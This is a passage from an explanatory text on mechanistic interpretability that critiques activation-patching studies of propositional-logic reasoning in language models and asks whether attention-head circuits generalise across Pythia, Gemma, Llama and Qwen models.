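The researchers then used activation patching to follow a single fact, the truth value of B. In one example, the corrupted prompt is "A is True, B is True, (¬A or ¬B) is", whose answer is False. In the clean prompt, B is False, so the answer is True. They copied the residual stream from the clean run into the corrupted one, one position and one layer at a time, and recorded where this restored the answer "True".

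In Qwen3 8B, patching first had an effect at B's truth value, then at the closing bracket, and finally at the last "is". When A was the changed fact instead, patching also had an effect at B's truth value. The word there was the same in both prompts, so that position must have contained information about A. The researchers conclude that information gathers at boundary tokens, the last tokens of each fact or expression, before it reaches the end of the prompt.

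The start and end of this path would be the same in any transformer that solves the task. Before the first layer, the two prompts differ only at the changed word, so patching any other position has no effect. After the last layer, the model computes its answer from the final position alone, so only a patch there can change the answer. The discovery is the route in between, especially the stop at the closing bracket, since an attention head could have carried B's value directly to the final position.

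That route can't be the same in both prompt orders. When the expression comes first, the closing bracket comes before the facts. Attention heads can't read from later positions, so the bracket can't contain the value of the expression. The sequence of stages is the same in both orders, but the position where the facts are combined must differ.

The bracket may also matter less than its position at the end of the expression. One could test this by removing brackets that don't affect the meaning. The test is worth doing because redundant brackets were enough to reverse phi-1.5's answers in Sun's experiments.

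A patching effect also doesn't show what the patched position contains. The researchers took one clean prompt, with A true, B false and the answer True, and changed the facts in three ways. For each change, they measured how far patching the final "is" in late layers shifted the logit difference. The shifts are as the researchers report them, and the middle column follows from the rule.

| Facts changed | Right answer after the change | Average shift |
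|---|---|---|
| B | False | 2.0 |
| A | True | 0.8 |
| A and B | True | 2.5 |

The largest shift came from a change that leaves the value of the expression the same. If the final position carried only that value, the shift should be large in the first row and near zero in the others. The position must therefore also carry something else, perhaps which facts were true or how strongly the model favours its answer. This is one prompt in one model, but it shows why "information arrives here in late layers" is a weaker claim than "the model has worked out the expression here".

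### Facts in late layers

In Qwen3, patching the truth values at the facts' own positions still had a fairly large effect in late layers, even after the facts' information had moved to other positions. The researchers call this fact retrospection. They suggest that heads in middle layers use the facts to look up which value belongs to which variable, and that late layers keep using the facts when the problem is hard.

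The architecture does not force this result, since a model could in principle finish using the facts halfway through. The models also tended to make more late use of the facts on harder problems, with a mean correlation of 0.449 (p = 0.0004). This correlation is unlikely to be due to chance, but difficulty would account for only about a fifth of the variation in late use.

The name suggests that the model goes back to facts it has already used. A late effect would also appear if some heads first read those facts in late layers, which would fit the lazy reasoning described in *A Implies B*. To distinguish the two, researchers could block attention to the facts in the middle layers only, then in the late layers only. If the model is going back to the facts, blocking late attention should hurt performance on hard problems but have little effect on easy ones. If it is reading them for the first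 time, blocking attention to them in the middle layers should make little difference.

Difficulty could also inflate the measure. Suppose a patch raises the logit difference between "True" and "False" by 1. The probability of "True" rises from 0.50 to 0.73 if the model was undecided, but only from 0.99 to 0.996 if it was nearly certain. An effect measured in probabilities will therefore tend to look bigger on harder problems, where the model is less certain, even when the patch changes the logits by the same amount.

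### What the heads contribute

The fourth finding is that particular heads carry out these steps. The researchers sorted heads by fixed rules about their attention patterns, and found three main roles:

- **Splitting heads** attend to the commas between facts and expressions, and lie mostly in early layers.
- **Transmission heads** collect information within a fact or an expression and pass it towards the last token. They occur at all depths. Some of them link a variable to its truth value.
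- **Fact-retrieval heads** attend from the expression or the final "is" to the words "True" and "False". They are most common in middle and late layers.

Many heads fit more than one of these roles, and the researchers call the categories idealised. Other heads seem to do nothing for the task. One in layer 7 of Qwen3 8B attends almost entirely to the first token, even on unrelated text such as "The weather is sunny, I am".

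When Qwen3 gets an answer wrong, the heads still show the same patterns, with splitting heads attending to commas and fact-retrieval heads attending to the truth values. These roles may well be necessary for a right answer, but their presence can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The researchers suspect that in these cases the heads interact poorly or the MLP blocks combine their outputs incorrectly. Some failures disappear when the model can write out its reasoning first.

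To test the roles causally, the researchers ablated increasing numbers of heads from each group and compared the damage with that from ablating random heads. The roles separated cleanly only in the two Qwen3 models. In Llama, the damage levelled off by the eighth ablated head, which makes the roles hard to tell apart. In Mistral, ablating random heads also did serious damage, so the harm from ablating a named group is weak evidence of that group's role.

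The division of labour among heads is therefore much less certain than the sequence of stages, which recurred in all four models. The models still differed in emphasis within that sequence, with the final token dominating in Llama, the facts having more influence in Qwen3, and Mistral in between.

*Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (Nguyen, Dang and Inoue, 2026) gives some support for a broad order in longer problems, where models write out each step of a deduction. The heads that read facts and rules were in earlier layers than the heads that select which fact or rule to use next. Patching about 3% of heads at the point of selection restored most of the correct behaviour. Ablating the identified heads sharply reduced accuracy on two deduction benchmarks, while ablating the same number of random heads had little effect. Ablating the identified heads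 also somewhat reduced performance on a test of general knowledge, so they are not exclusive to deduction.

### Only the right answers

The PropLogic-MI analysis includes a pair of prompts only if the model answers both correctly. This is sensible, because patching between two wrong answers would be hard to interpret. But in most conditions only about 35% to 40% of pairs passed for Llama and Mistral, so the findings for these models describe a minority of the prompts.

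Some of those pairs may be lucky guesses. With only two possible answers, a model that guesses at random will get both prompts right a quarter of the time. Suppose a model can solve 15% of the pairs and guesses at random on the rest. It will pass 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.25, or about 36%, and more than half of those passes will be luck. Real models' guesses aren't evenly random, so this is not an estimate for Llama or Mistral, but a 36% pass rate is compatible with a model that rarely applies the rule.

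Researchers could reduce the problem by using groups of four prompts, one for each combination of truth values for A and B, and keeping only the groups that a model gets entirely right. Random guessing would pass only one group in 16. Researchers could also run the same analysis on the prompts the model gets wrong. If the stages look the same on those prompts, they are part of how the model reads such prompts in general, and something else determines whether it gets the logic right.

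### Experiments that would identify the operations

The PropLogic-MI study used ablation and patching, the same tools as a circuit study, but applied them to regions and layers as well as heads. This mostly showed when and where each part of the prompt matters. The researchers acknowledge that they don't know what the MLP blocks compute and can't rule out statistical shortcuts that resemble logic.

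A good test of the operations would begin with the two-step prompts, because they have an intermediate value. Suppose the base prompt is "A is False, B is A and True, C is True, B and C is". B is false, so the answer is False. In the source prompt, "or" replaces the first "and", which makes B true although A is still false. A researcher would copy the state at the end of B's definition from the source into the base, then repeat this with C false in the base.

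| C in the base | If the state carries only A | If it carries B's value | If it simply favours "True" |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | False | True | True |
| False | False | False | True |

The state can't contain the final answer, because C comes later in the prompt. If the outputs matched the column for B's value, this would show that later steps combine the copied value with C, as the rule requires. As in the earlier example of adding three numbers, the researcher would also have to check that the state doesn't hold A and the word "or" separately, leaving a later layer to work out B.

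Simpler methods can check whether an intermediate value is present. *Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models* (2025) describes two such methods for sums like 2 + 3 × 3. One converts the residual stream at each layer into logits and checks whether the top ten tokens include 9, the intermediate product. The other trains a linear probe to predict the product from the activations. The top-ten check would help little with logic, because "True" and "False" are both likely to rank highly whatever B is. A probe could work on prompts where B and the final answer differ, but the swap would still be necessary because the model may not use the value the probe reads to produce its answer.

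The swap can also distinguish between some formulas that always give the same answer. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes training GPT-2 Small to compute "(X and Y) or Z", which is equivalent to "(X or Z) and (Y or Z)". The training used only inputs and answers, so the model could have learned either formula. Suppose that only Y is true in the base, which makes the answer false, and only Z is true in the source. Copying the value of "X and Y" from the source leaves the answer false, because "X and Y" is false in both. Copying the value of "X or Z" makes the answer true, because "X or Z" is true in the source and "Y or Z" is already true in the base.

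Li and colleagues started without any intermediate variables and used distributed alignment search to look for the final answer. They found an early location where swaps worked as predicted about 78% of the time. They then grouped inputs so that nearly all swaps within a group succeeded. In one group, "X and Y" was almost always false, so the answer was almost always the same as Z. The location therefore seemed to carry Z rather than the answer. They repeated this procedure and found a location for "X and Y", then an earlier one for X. They conclude that the model uses the first formula.

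The same approach would not settle every case in PropLogic-MI. The expression (¬A or ¬B) is equivalent to "not (A and B)", but the intermediate values in the two versions are opposites. Copying ¬A from one prompt to another has the same effect as copying A, so researchers cannot use a swap to find out which one the model stores. They would need expressions like the one with X, Y and Z, where the alternatives combine different variables.

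For the MLP blocks, they could look for the place where the two facts stop contributing separately. Let s be the logit of "True" minus the logit of "False", and run "A or B" with all four combinations of truth values:

I = s(both true) − s(only A true) − s(only B true) + s(both false).

If the two facts' effects on s add, I is 0. Suppose instead that the model is equally sure of every answer, so s is 4 in the first three cases and −4 when both facts are false. Then I = 4 − 4 − 4 − 4 = −8. In the patching experiments, changing two facts together in early layers had close to the sum of their separate effects, so the model probably combines them later. Calculating I from what each MLP block adds to the final logits would show which blocks contribute to the interaction. Swapping those blocks' outputs between prompts would then test whether they produce the value that "or" requires, or only a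 signal that happens to agree with it on these prompts.

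## Checking whether an explanation holds in other models

In GPT-2 Small, head 9 of layer 9 is one of the name mover heads that copy the indirect object to the output. But there is no reason to expect head 9 of layer 9 to do this in another model, even a GPT-2 Small retrained on the same text from different random starting weights (a different seed). All the heads in a layer read the same residual stream and add their outputs to it, so their numbering is arbitrary. Rearranging the twelve heads, along with their weights, into any of the roughly 479 million possible orders would not change what the network computes.

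In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) concludes that a list of head numbers from one model doesn't generalise to others. Comparing circuits for two prompts or two tasks avoids this problem, because both circuits come from the same model. To compare two models, a researcher needs a rule for what counts as the same part or the same process.

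### What can be matched

If an attention head helps one model choose between "is" and "are", a researcher could look for several kinds of counterpart in another model.

| What to match | Claim about the other model | Why a match may mean little |
|---|---|---|
| Relative depth | A head about 80% of the way through does this job | Many unrelated heads are at that depth |
| Attention pattern | A head attends from the end of the prompt to the subject | Heads with the same pattern can copy different things |
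| Causal effect | Ablating a head harms agreement | The head may matter for most tasks |
| Role | A head carries the subject's number | The steps before and after it may differ |
| Algorithm | The same steps occur in the same order | A vague description fits any model that solves the task |

A loose matching rule makes agreement between models easy to find. For example, a rule that accepts any head in the last third of GPT-2 Small accepts 48 of its 144 heads. Allowing a transformation between the models also loosens the rule. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) reports that features from models trained with two different seeds match once one model's activations are rotated. A rotation can turn any one direction into any other, so a single feature could always be matched. The result is informative only if the same rotation has to align many features whose angles to one another could have differed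 between the models.

### The universality hypothesis

The universality hypothesis is that models trained on similar tasks learn similar features and circuits. Olah and colleagues wrote in 2020, in a passage that Trott quotes, that researchers could compile a "periodic table of visual features" if the strongest version were true. If the hypothesis were mostly false, they wrote, researchers would have to study a few important models and "hope they stop changing every year".

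Early tests mostly compared neurons. According to *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), a 2019 study found few direct matches between neurons in different networks, but Gurnee and colleagues (2024) found neurons with consistent meanings in separately trained GPT-2 models. Finding matching neurons in two models doesn't establish that the models use them in the same steps. In the group-composition networks, for example, researchers found the same representations in network after network and still disagreed about the algorithm.

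The clock and pizza networks looked like a counterexample to universality. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues point out that if small networks learned unrelated circuits for the same task, a large language model might contain many such circuits at once, which would make them very hard to identify. They think their own results restore the possibility that universality holds.

Universality also matters when people use a model to learn about the world. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) warns against treating a circuit from a model trained on disease data as an account of the disease, unless the circuit also appears when the model is retrained with other random seeds.

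### Different heads, same algorithm

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) compared Pythia models of different sizes, and compared each model at different points in its training. Each Pythia model has 154 checkpoints, which are copies saved as it trained on 300 billion tokens. The team measured behaviour in models with up to 12 billion parameters and searched for circuits in those with 70 million to 2.8 billion.

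The four tasks were identifying indirect objects, Greater-Than, subject–verb agreement, and choosing a pronoun to fit a name, such as completing "So Paul is such a good cook, isn't" with "he". At each checkpoint, Tigges and colleagues used EAP-IG to find the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

Models of different sizes generally learned each task after a similar amount of text, and the relevant heads also appeared at similar times. Most models had induction heads after about 2 billion tokens. Name mover heads appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens, just before or while the models learned the indirect-object task.

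After that, functions kept moving between heads. In Pythia-160M, head 6 of layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped being one at 30 billion. Head 9 of layer 5 was the main successor head, meaning that it raised the score of the next item in a sequence, such as "12" after "11". It lost this behaviour towards the end of training, just as head 0 of layer 11 was gaining it. The model's performance stayed about the same throughout.

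Tigges and colleagues checked whether the algorithm stayed the same only for indirect objects. They first worked out the circuit in the fully trained Pythia-160M. It has much the same three steps as in GPT-2 Small, from induction heads to S-inhibition heads to name movers, but copy suppression heads also help in the last step by lowering the score of the repeated name. For each step, they calculated

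share = total effect of the heads that pass a test for the expected role / total effect of all heads,

where the effects are absolute values from path patching. For the last step, the effects are on the logit difference. For the second step, they are on the name movers, and for the first, on the S-inhibition heads.

In models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, these shares stayed roughly level once the circuit had formed, generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step. This is better evidence of a shared algorithm than overlapping edges would be, because it depends on what the heads do and which later heads they affect.

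The algorithm could change without changing the shares. Suppose name movers have a total effect of 2, copy suppression heads 0.8, and all other heads 1.2. The share for the last step counts the first two groups, so it is 2.8/4, or 70%. If their effects were swapped, the share would still be 70%, although the model would now work mainly by suppressing the wrong name instead of copying the right one. The test for the first step is also lenient, because a head passes if its score for induction or for attending to duplicates is above average, though Tigges and colleagues also inspected these heads by hand. They scored only checkpoints at which every type of head had appeared, so the shares can't show whether the model used a different algorithm earlier in training.

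The circuits also differed between models. Pythia-160M's has no duplicate token heads, whereas those of the larger models do. Copy suppression heads make the Pythia models better at choosing the right name but make GPT-2 Small worse at it. The models share an algorithm only if the description omits such details. All the Pythia models have the same architecture and training setup, and Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that other model families, or harder tasks with more possible solutions, might give different results.

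### Predicting a larger model's circuit

If small and large models have corresponding circuits, a circuit from the small model should help researchers find the one in the large model. Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, tested this mainly on Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. Their method learns the correspondence:

1. Score every attention head and MLP block in the small model for its importance to a task.
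2. Multiply this list of scores by a matrix W to get a predicted score for every component in the large model.
3. Convert each predicted score into a number m between 0 and 1. Run the large model with each component's activation set to m times its clean value plus (1 − m) times its corrupted value.
4. Adjust W so that the large model's output stays close to normal while the average m stays low.

Without the second condition in step 4, W could succeed by keeping every component.

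W links the 528 components of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to the 700 components of a 3-billion-parameter one, so it has 369,600 entries. A matrix of that size can turn any single list of scores into any circuit, so success on the task used to train W is weak evidence of a real correspondence between the models. Training W on five tasks and testing it on a sixth is more informative.

The table gives the CPR score from the MIB benchmark, which is the area under the faithfulness curve across circuit sizes. An untrained W scores 0.25 on every task.

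| Task | Direct search in the 3B model | W trained on the same task | W trained on the other five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| Multiple choice | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Addition | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.51 |
| Subtraction | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| Science, easy | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| Science, hard | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.38 |

For each of the six tasks, W was trained on the other five. The predicted circuits beat the untrained baseline on all six tasks and direct search on four. Beating direct search means little on two of those four, addition and subtraction, because direct search scored at most 0.01 above an untrained W on them.

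Transfer was weaker over larger gaps in size, and in Qwen. Shao and colleagues report the best transferred score as a percentage of the direct one. On multiple choice, the transferred score was 50% of the direct score from the 1B to the 8B Llama model (0.51 against 1.02) and 28% from the smallest Qwen model to the next (0.30 against 1.07). But an untrained W would already score about 0.25, which is 25% and 23% of those direct scores. If we subtract 0.25 from every score, the percentages fall to 34% and 6%. From GPT-2 Small to GPT-2 Medium, the transferred circuits for indirect objects scored at most 0.25, compared with 1.42 for direct search.

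Surprisingly, W did better on addition after training on the other five tasks (0.51) than after training on addition itself (0.29). The amount of training data doesn't explain this, since both versions used more than 30,000 prompts. It could matter for multiple choice, where the two versions used 110 and 65,170 prompts. Shao and colleagues think W learns a correspondence between functions that many tasks use. A less interesting possibility is that W learns which parts of the large model almost every task needs. Li and Subramani found many such parts, and a circuit made of them would do fairly well on any task.

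One control gives some evidence against this. Shao and colleagues shuffled the small model's scores among its components before applying W, and the results fell to between 0.25 and 0.40. But the 0.40 was on the easy science questions, where the unshuffled scores gave only 0.47, so most of the gain there didn't depend on which components mattered in the small model. A better control would give W the small model's scores for a different task. If the predicted circuit works just as well, it probably consists of general-purpose components.

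The result in the study also depended on the matching rule. Matching layers by relative depth alone scored 0.25 on every task, the same as an untrained W. Replacing W with a more flexible, nonlinear map raised the average score on the training task from 0.38 to 0.50 but lowered it on unseen tasks from 0.44 to 0.32. Even successful transfer only identifies important components in the large model, without explaining what they do.

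### A syntactic circuit through training

In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) tracked subject–verb agreement through training in Pythia-1B and ten seeds of Pythia-410M. In a typical pair of prompts, "The key to the cabinet" should be followed by "is" and "The keys to the cabinet" by "are". A model gets credit only if it completes both correctly.

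At step 512 of 143,000, the models still preferred the singular verb whatever the subject was. By step 2,000, the ten seeds had a median accuracy of 97%. The circuit kept changing after that, although median accuracy was still 92% at the end of training.

At each checkpoint, Yao and colleagues ranked the MLP neurons at the subject's position and counted how many they needed to reach 50% on two measures, necessity and sufficiency. Necessity is the share of the model's preference for the right verb that mean ablation removes. Sufficiency here is how far the preference moves towards the other verb when activations from the other prompt in the pair replace the originals. In Pythia-1B, the count fell from 555 neurons at step 2,000 to 21 at step 18,000, and was 31 at the end of training. In eight of the ten Pythia-410M seeds, it fell from 345–766 neurons to 6–58, and the smaller sets were mostly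 subsets of the larger ones.

The other two seeds had sudden setbacks in training. In one, the final circuit contained none of the 12 neurons that had been enough at step 50,000, although the setback had not made the model worse at agreement. A model can evidently replace all of these neurons and keep the behaviour.

The heads that carry the subject's number to the verb's position also changed during training. In Pythia-1B, two heads in layer 15 carried it early in training, and a head in layer 13 had replaced them by step 18,000. The leading head changed in six of the ten Pythia-410M seeds. At the end of training, it was on average 83% of the way through the network, close to the 81% in Pythia-1B. But the match in depth is loose, because the head's position ranged from layer 16 to layer 23 across seeds, in a network with layers numbered 0 to 23.

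Yao and colleagues built a circuit of one head and 18 neurons for the final checkpoint of Pythia-1B, choosing some of the components by hand. Ten neurons at the subject's position respond to plural nouns. The head, in layer 13, carries grammatical number to the end of the prompt, almost entirely along one direction. The other eight neurons, at the end of the prompt, raise or lower the scores of singular and plural verbs. The circuit leaves out the first MLP block, which may create the number signal, so it explains how the model passes on number better than how it detects it.

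They tested this circuit on other sentences without changing it.

| Test | Example | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Original template | The guard near the doctors | 83% |
| Subject relative clause | The guard that liked the doctor | 89% |
| Object relative clause | The guard that the doctor liked | 80% |
| Nothing after the subject | The guard | 78% |
| 80 sentences from Wikipedia | The origins of Imagism | 82% |
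| Adjective before the subject | The tall guard near the doctors | 83% |
| Phrase at the start | At the office, the guard near the doctors | 85% |
| Longer phrase in between | The guard near the respected senior doctors | 88% |
| 13 new subjects | The lawyer near the doctors | 82% |
| 36 new pairs of verbs | "runs" or "run" | 85% |
| Adverb before the verb | The guard near the doctors often | 42% |

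The full model still preferred the right verb after an adverb, so the failure is in the circuit. Extra distance and a change of position don't seem to be the cause, because the circuit still worked with the longer phrase and with the phrase at the start. Yao and colleagues suspect that the eight neurons at the end of the circuit work only when the verb comes straight after a noun. They suggest keeping the earlier parts of the circuit and searching for the neurons that do the last step after an adverb. If such neurons exist, the three-step account may still hold, but with a different list of neurons. If the head has also lost its effect, the account of how the number travels is wrong for these sentences.

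These tests cover new sentences in one model. Yao and colleagues didn't build a similar circuit in any of the ten seeds, so we don't know whether all ten use the same three steps.

### Evidence from other languages

In *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024) found a similar arrangement in Gemma 2B. One head writes the subject's number to the residual stream, and a small set of neurons in the last MLP blocks reads it. They used English sentences to find the direction that carries the number, and changing the activations along it also switched Spanish verbs between singular and plural. This is strong evidence that the two languages share a signal, because they used no Spanish to find the direction.

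*Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) extends the comparison to 29 languages and six models from five families. Languages whose verbs visibly agree with their subjects share many of the relevant heads, and these heads have similar attention patterns. Within a multilingual model, researchers can match heads by number, so overlap is easy to measure. The study also tests whether circuits are more alike when both languages require agreement, which is more informative than checking only whether they overlap.

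Pythia and Gemma come from different developers, but some of the similarity between their circuits is unavoidable and so isn't evidence of universality. Only attention moves information between positions in a transformer, so any transformer that solves the task must have some head that carries information about the subject towards the verb. The models could have spread this information over dozens of heads or many directions, so it is more informative that one head and one direction carry so much of it in both.

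### Trott's proposals

Trott proposes five ways in which circuits in two models can correspond:

- **Function**: they do the same job.
- **Position**: they are at similar depths.
- **Development**: they appear at similar points in training.
- **Relations**: they connect to other components in similar ways.
- **Configuration**: they occupy similar regions of the space of weights or activations.

Induction heads do well on the first four kinds of correspondence. They appear in models of many sizes, at similar depths and at similar points in training, and they work with previous token heads. Trott thinks function is probably the only correspondence that is strictly necessary, while the others add confidence and help describe how models differ.

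To try out the framework, Trott measured how strongly attention heads attend to the previous token in four Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters, using nine seeds of each. Heads that attend strongly to the previous token appeared after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. The curves of attention over training correlated at an average of 0.99 between seeds of the same size and 0.95 between sizes. These correlations are less impressive than they look, because any two curves that start low, rise at around the same time and level off will correlate strongly. The heads' positions varied more. In the smallest model, which has six layers, they were usually in layer 3 in some seeds and layer 4 in others. Trott measured only attention patterns and notes that this doesn't establish what the heads do.

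As an example of circuits that match in function, Trott's *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited* gives two circuits whose removal changes behaviour in similar ways. By that standard, the two versions of the multiplying device have the same circuit, so this kind of match isn't enough to establish that two models share an algorithm.

Trott argues that researchers would still need to generalise across models even if automated tools could soon analyse every new one from scratch, because they would need a way to describe how the models resemble one another. Trott hopes for a classification that predicts which models will share which mechanisms. *What, Where, and How* (2026), a study of models that write code, similarly argues for splitting universality into several questions that can have different answers.

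### A procedure

Suppose a researcher wants to claim that one late head carries most of the information about the subject's number in Pythia models generally.

1. **State the level of the claim.** "Head 7 of layer 13 carries the number" is about Pythia-1B alone. "One late head carries it" is about a role and could hold elsewhere. "The model detects plurals, passes on the number and adjusts the verb" is about an algorithm and needs tests of all three steps. Evidence at one level may not hold at the next. In the logic study, for example, the sequence of stages recurred in all four models, but the heads' roles separated cleanly in only two.

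2. **Fix the matching rule before looking at the other models.** The rule here could be that the best head must reach 50% on both necessity and sufficiency, and must be in the last third of the network. The same step should fix the prompts, the ablation and any transformation allowed between models, because a researcher who chooses them afterwards can usually find something that matches.

3. **Include a model that should differ.** It could be a network with random weights, or one that researchers have trained to solve the task in another way. If the rule finds a match there too, it is too loose. The flexible maps of Sutter and colleagues would have failed this check, since they found the indirect-object algorithm in random networks. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) includes controls of this kind. On its measure of how widely other models share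 a representation, trained vision models averaged 0.196, while a representation built from raw pixels scored only 0.031. A rule can also be too strict to find real similarities, or too coarse to notice real differences. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) found strikingly similar large-scale structure in four seeds but some differences in how it developed, and notes the tension between hoping for universality and wanting to detect such differences.

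4. **Report every model, including the failures.** By the 50% rule, the claim holds in seven of the ten Pythia-410M seeds that Yao and colleagues studied. In the other three, the best head scored 49%, 34% and 32%. The report should separate models that can't do the task from models that do it without a matching head, since only the second kind count against the claim. It should also say how closely related the models are, because ten seeds of one model are much weaker evidence about language models in general than ten models from different families.
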